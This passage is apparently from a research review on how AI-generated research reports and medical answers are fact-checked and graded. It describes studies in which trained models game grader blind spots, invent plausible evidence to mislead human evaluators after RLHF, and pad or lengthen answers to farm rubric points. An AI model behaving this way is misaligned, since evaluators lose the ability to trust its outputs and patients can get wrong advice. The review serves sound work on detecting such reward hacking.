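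The models also supplied new evidence. An expert who missed a paper in the initial search could learn about it from the challenger's argument. That would help whether the expert was auditing an old label or writing a new one. To test the effect of the auditing role itself, researchers could give one group of experts the model's evidence before they label a claim, and another group the same evidence as a challenge to an existing label.

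In another of the team's experiments, models took over as auditors, and the result was more accurate on the hidden claims than either model alone. It made little difference whether the stronger model audited the weaker one or the other way round. Huang and colleagues infer that the available evidence limits an audit more than the auditor's skill does. If that also applies to people, the experts improved mainly because they had more evidence.

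Planted errors are also much easier to settle than some real claims. Once a model points out that a report has switched two studies or changed 1,000 to 300, an expert can confirm it by opening the paper. But one report called reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, the most promising approach to scheduling construction projects under changing conditions. The expert marked the claim inconclusive because recent surveys did not show that the method was better than the alternatives. Another specialist might accept "most promising" as a reasonable summary of the same surveys. The 90.9% is weak evidence of how well audits handle such judgments.

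The case that auditing is worth doing in practice is stronger than the case that experts are especially good at it. Auditing increased expert time by about half and removed 43 of the 56 known errors from the team's hidden test claims. Labelling everything a second time would have taken experts longer, and nobody has shown that it would have found as many errors.

### How the automatic checkers compared

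The team also used the revised key to compare automatic checkers, all running on GPT-4.1. VeriScore, SAFE and two similar tools split each sentence into atomic claims and judge them mainly from search snippets. DeepFact-Eval checks each sentence as a whole, using the full report as context. It searches for documents, summarizes them, then uses follow-up questions to find details the summaries left out. If it still lacks enough evidence, it searches again. GPT-Researcher is a general research agent that the team adapted for checking claims.

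| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims it passed | Unsupported claims it caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37% | 75% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 51% | 60% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 41% | 80% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58% | 60% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 99% | 20–25% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88% | 75% |

The last column is an estimate from the published accuracy, precision and recall. For example, about 60 of every 100 claims in the test set are supported, and SAFE passes 24 of them. Since 76% of the claims it passes are supported, it also passes about eight of the 40 unsupported claims and catches the other 32 or so, about 80%.

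The four tools that rely on snippets did no better than a checker that passed every claim, which would score about 60%. They still caught many errors. SAFE and VeriScore caught about as many as DeepFact-Eval, but their accuracy was low because they also rejected most of the sound claims. Research claims often depend on evidence scattered through a paper, and a snippet is unlikely to contain all of it. The scoring rule makes this worse, because a sentence fails if the checker rejects even one of its atomic claims.

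GPT-Researcher made the opposite mistake and passed nearly everything, often because it found a paper on the right topic and didn't check the details. DeepFact-Eval did much better at both tasks combined, but its thorough checking cost $1.16 per claim, or $116 for a report with 100 claims. Checking claims in groups of ten cut this to $0.21 each and lowered accuracy to 76.3%. With GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.1, accuracy rose to 87.2%.

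DeepFact-Eval also misses errors that an expert can catch by reading the work a cited paper describes. One report claimed that some researchers propose training dedicated models to evaluate long texts. DeepFact-Eval passed the claim because the cited paper describes earlier work that way. The expert opened the earlier work and found that the researchers had used existing language models as graders instead of training a new one.

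The comparison probably favours DeepFact-Eval. Two versions of it had challenged the answer key before the final scoring, and the experts had accepted some of their arguments. Huang and colleagues gave SAFE and the other snippet tools no chance to challenge the key, because none of them outperformed DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims. Cecil and Freedman's model grader had a similar advantage over graders added later, whose flags nobody had adjudicated. The gap of 24.9 points between DeepFact-Eval and the best snippet tool is probably too large for this advantage to explain fully, but smaller differences deserve more caution.

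### Errors in other answer keys

DeepFact-Eval also disagreed with many labels in older datasets, and some of those labels were hard to defend. SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with research abstracts, labels as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 "is not associated with breast cancer". The supporting abstract found no convincing link between breast cancer and *common* variants of the gene, a restriction that whoever approved the label apparently overlooked. Other research has linked rare variants to a higher risk, so the general claim is false.

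Another SciFact label may be out of date. According to the label, medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults, which is what earlier studies found. Newer studies with longer follow-up report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. They cover a broader range of conditions than the original claim, so an auditor would have to decide whether they contradict it or only mean it should be worded more narrowly.

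DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from SciFact's labels on 29 of 188 claims. For 12 of these, the abstract did not justify SciFact's label. The experts could settle only 10 of the remaining 17, and they preferred DeepFact-Eval's explanation in four of those 10. Huang and colleagues extrapolate from these results to estimate that DeepFact-Eval's accuracy on SciFact is 94.7%, rather than the initial 84.6%.

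That estimate is probably too high. The team checked only the claims where DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the SciFact label, so the check could change its apparent mistakes to correct answers, but any answer that matched a wrong SciFact label still counted as correct.

Experts rechecked 30 disputed claims from ExpertQA, a set of answers that specialists had graded. They saw neither the original label nor DeepFact-Eval's verdict, and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. They could use search engines and language models, though, so some of this agreement may come from using tools similar to DeepFact-Eval's.

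### Keeping the key from drifting towards its challengers

An answer key that models can challenge may come to reflect their search habits. If most challengers search the same websites and overlook papers that require a subscription, they will raise well-documented objections based on open papers but miss errors that only the subscription papers would reveal. An auditor who compares only the arguments on file could then make reasonable decisions each time and still move the key away from the full literature. A later model with the same search habits would score well against that key.

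The risk will grow if models replace the human auditors, as Huang and colleagues plan for most future updates. An auditor and a challenger built on similar models may both accept the same weak argument.

The team proposes several safeguards. Maintainers would audit a challenger's objections only if the challenger beats the current key on the hidden test claims. They would also use those claims to watch for any decline in accuracy. Experts would review the key again once more than about 5% of its labels had changed. Every version would have a number and a list of changes, and researchers would have to say which version they used, so that nobody compares scores from different keys.

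These measures should expose a serious loss of accuracy but are less suited to detecting gradual drift. Most of the hidden claims contain definite planted errors, and a key could be right on all of those while its labels for claims that something is "most promising" drifted toward the models' preferences. The maintainers will also need new hidden claims, because the experts have now seen the current ones and future models may learn them from the published benchmark.

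The expert review may not be independent either. When experts rechecked the labels about a month after the main study, they agreed with 92.7% of their earlier decisions, but they could see all the models' verdicts and arguments. A better test for drift would be to have specialists who haven't seen those arguments research a random sample of claims, including ones no model has disputed. If these specialists disagree with the key, an auditor would still need to examine the evidence before changing it, because the experts' initial labels show how many errors unaided specialists can miss.

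A stricter rule for changing labels doesn't solve the problem by itself. When Huang and colleagues required both the human auditor and a model auditor to approve each change, accuracy on the hidden claims rose from about 86% to 88% in the second audit but fell slightly, from 90.9% to 90.2%, in the third. The rule blocked some good changes as well as bad ones, and it let a model overrule the expert by rejecting a change.

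## What models learn when the grader cannot see the errors

If an answer key turns out to be wrong, researchers can correct it and score the models again. Mistakes in the grades used for training are harder to undo, because the model has already become more likely to write whatever earned a high grade.

Suppose a model in training writes two answers to a question about methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis. One calls the drug an antibiotic, and the other tells patients to take it once a day, when the correct schedule is once a week. A grader without medical training rejects the antibiotic answer and accepts the daily dose. Training on these verdicts makes the model more likely to recommend daily doses.

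Over many questions, the effect adds up. Suppose the grader catches every obvious error and accepts everything else, and training removes the obvious errors without changing the ratio of correct answers to subtle errors:

| Share of answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 75% |
| Obvious error | 20% | 0% |
| Subtle error | 20% | 25% |
| Accepted by the grader | 80% | 100% |

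The model has improved, but subtle errors are now more common. The grader's recall has fallen from 50% to zero, although the grader hasn't changed.

The outcome is worse if the grader also rejects some correct answers, perhaps because careful qualifications make them sound unsure. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use a simplified mathematical model of training to show that accuracy rises when J is positive and falls when it is negative, where

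J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and, at first, 50% of incorrect ones. The difference between these rates, J, is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the model improves. Once only subtle errors are left, the grader accepts every incorrect answer, so J falls to 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1 and further training makes the model less accurate.

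### Random mistakes do less harm than blind spots

A grader that makes mistakes at random may reward an error once and penalize it the next time, so much of the effect cancels out. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write programs. They randomly chose groups of attempts at the same problem and reversed every grade in each chosen group. With 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within one percentage point of the score with correct grades. With 30% reversed, it was about two points lower. The true losses could be somewhat larger, given the margins of error.

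These experiments don't cover errors that a grader misses every time. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the real program tests with a small model grader, the best score was 0.70, compared with 0.90 with the real tests. This result comes from a single training run, and the model grader may simply have made more mistakes.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) separates the two effects more clearly. In one experiment, the grader accepted any wrong answer that contained a particular trigger, and training collapsed as the model learned to exploit it. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally.

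The model doesn't have to plan any deception to exploit faulty tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that three unrelated models already produced the same characteristic wrong outputs before training, so the tests only had to reward them.

### Misled evaluators in 2024

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary training can make a model's errors harder for people to catch. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train one model to predict people's ratings, then train another to earn high predicted ratings.

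The team chose two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One version of the reward was based on people's verdicts on such arguments, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbot answers. In the programming task, the model was rewarded if its program passed the two easiest official tests. A pilot had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests, so this reward approximated human checking.

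Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The ten programmers, all engineering or computer science students, had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

| Before → after training | Reading, task verdicts | Reading, Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
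| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers themselves barely became more accurate. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions it could answer don't distort the result. In the first column, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on two-option questions, which is worse than chance.

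The evaluators put in no less effort with the trained model, and the programmers spent slightly longer on its programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model had become better at inventing plausible evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the official tests, and its mistake was easier to find.

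In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded answers for being correct. The model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

The models were small even for 2024, and three minutes is very little time to check a long passage. The result is still relevant to specialized fields, where a layperson may miss an error however long they look. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reported a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, but misleading language also became more common, including true statements that give a false impression.

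### Rewarding supported claims

An automatic claim checker can replace the human evaluator. But if the reward is only the share of claims that are supported, as measured by FActScore, a model can get a perfect score by making a single safe claim.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to close this loophole. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with a version of VeriScore that checks an answer in under five seconds instead of two minutes. The reward was

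F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

where T is the number of claims and F is the number supported. B is 1 if a model grader prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The second term rewards detail and the third rewards relevance and general quality, with λ and μ setting their weights.

The relevance term is there because a model can also exploit a reward for detail by adding correct but irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying he was an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law.

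The team tried different combinations of the three terms and averaged the results over six sets of questions:

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Supported share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
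| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding only the supported share of claims did not make the answers less detailed, possibly because of the "+ 1" in the formula's denominator. The team added it to avoid dividing by zero, but with it, one supported claim out of one earns only 0.5, while nine out of nine earn 0.9. Answers did get shorter in a preliminary stage, when the model learned to imitate its own most precise answers and the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

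With the high weight on detail (λ = 0.1), going from 20 to 40 supported claims adds about 0.07 to the reward. Being better than the original answer adds 0.1, so padding can add almost as much reward as relevance, which probably explains why the padding came back.

The improvement in supported claims is large, but Chen and colleagues did not have people check it. Although they used different models for training and evaluation, both versions of VeriScore can reject true claims that web searches don't confirm. A medical model trained this way could therefore learn to leave out rare complications and repeat mistakes that appear on many websites. *FARCA* (2026) begins to address this by giving less weight to less reliable verdicts on claims.

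### Rubrics as rewards

Rubrics let developers reward qualities that claim checkers don't measure, such as advice on when to see a doctor. Physicians rarely write the rubrics from scratch. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per question from reference answers because medicine and science had too few expert rubrics.

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, had GPT-5.1 draft rubrics, which physicians revised until two of them agreed. The 7,034 rubrics cost about $15,000 and took 632 hours of physician time, or under five and a half minutes each, which leaves little time to look anything up. Training on these rubrics raised a small model's score on HealthBench Hard from 5.2% to 22.9%. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger model whose score on the same test rose from 23.0 to 46.0 over several stages of training, with the largest gain coming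 from fixed rubrics.

These are big improvements, but HealthBench also scores answers by adding up points for the criteria they meet. A model that has learned to satisfy many criteria will do well on it whether or not physicians would prefer its answers.

Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, did ask physicians. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on decisions about hospital patients. A larger model that could see what happened next to each patient wrote the rubrics. The trained model scored 84.9% on these rubrics, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5 and 75.3% for the model before training. Two orthopaedic surgeons and two family physicians then compared answers without knowing which model wrote them:

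| Trained model compared with | Surgeons preferred it | Family physicians preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 48.0% |
| Original model | 89.5% | 62.7% |

The surgeons and the family physicians both thought the model had improved. The rubric scored it above GPT-5, but the family physicians did not prefer it. Its answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-5's. The surgeons valued thoroughness, while the family physicians wanted the answer first and fewer unnecessary tests. The physicians also found dangerous gaps, such as answers that recommended a new drug without mentioning what the patient was already taking.

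Rubric training alone raised the score from 75.3% to about 78%. The rest of the gain came from merging the trained model with the original.

### When the rubric score rises and the answers get worse

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for points a model had earned by exploiting its grader. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions using either a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three frontier models checked the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met.

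| Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader, start → end of training | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| Strong grader, range during training | 15–21% | 19–28% |

The weak grader's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. Its mistakes were split about evenly between accepting answers that met only part of a criterion, giving credit for things the answer implied but didn't state, and accepting a related idea in place of the required one. As an example of the first kind, a grader might credit "mentions weekly dosing and blood tests" when the answer mentions only the blood tests.

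The stronger grader made about one-seventh as many of these mistakes, but the answers still got worse in other ways. In medicine, panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when they saw the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points while factual correctness fell by 0.85.

A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric points rewarded answers for including something, while only 9% depended on avoiding faults or on whether statements were true. The model could therefore gain points by adding material, some of which was wrong. Models wrote these rubrics, but HealthBench's physician-written rubrics have a milder form of the same imbalance, with 76% and 22.5% in the same two categories.

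*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found an even sharper conflict within HealthBench. Training Qwen3 4B on medical rubrics raised its ordinary HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on the physicians' consensus criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long answer.

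The researchers blame adding up points. A reminder to drink water can earn as much as a correct decision about emergency care, and is much easier to write. When they grouped the same criteria and awarded a group's points only when an answer met every criterion in it, the model recovered about a third of the loss. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none. Their full method raised the consensus score to 36.8, still well below the model's starting score.

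Models graded the answers in both studies, so neither shows directly that physicians would find the answers worse. The damage also depends on the subject. In the second study's writing and dialogue tasks, graders without a rubric mostly preferred the trained model.

### Checking the grader during training

A developer can grade some of the model's answers with a separate grader that is not used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps and counts the criteria that the training grader accepts but a stronger model from another company or family rejects. The choice of separate grader matters, because in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a grader from the same family as the training grader detected a smaller decline. A developer who keeps adjusting the reward until the separate grader approves is also, in effect, training on that grader's mistakes.

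The separate grader can show when to stop training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments with the weak grader, the training score kept rising until about the end, well after the panel's score had peaked. They also found a warning sign that needs no second grader. They measured how much less likely the model was to write certain answers without the rubric than with it. With a weak grader, this gap stopped shrinking around when the panel's score peaked.

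Model graders can share blind spots, so experts still need to check a random sample of the answers that the training grader accepted. The sample should come from the current version of the model, because its errors change during training. A small sample can miss serious errors entirely. If 5% of accepted answers contain one, a sample of 60 has about a 5% chance of including none of them (0.95^60).

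Quick checks may not help because, as Wen and colleagues point out, developers can be misled just like their evaluators. Experts should have time to consult sources and should not know which version of the model wrote an answer. Such checks seem to be rare in medicine. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) lists three studies that used model graders in training. None showed that this improved clinical outcomes, and in one, no human checked the grader.

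Planting errors in answers measures more directly what the grader misses. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested its reward before training by editing answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A developer with these results could fix the rubric before training a model on it.

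During training, the developer should plant errors in the model's latest answers and check whether the grader catches them. Repeating the original test would not reveal that the model's new style hides errors better, because a fixed grader will usually give the same verdicts on the same texts. If the grader misses 5 of 50 planted errors early on and 20 of 50 later, its miss rate has risen from 10% to 40%, and the rising scores it gives the model are less trustworthy.

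The planted errors also have to resemble those the model currently makes. In the example at the start of this section, the grader would keep catching every planted claim that methotrexate is an antibiotic, long after the model had stopped making that mistake and was recommending daily doses. Experts' spot checks can supply newer and subtler errors to plant.
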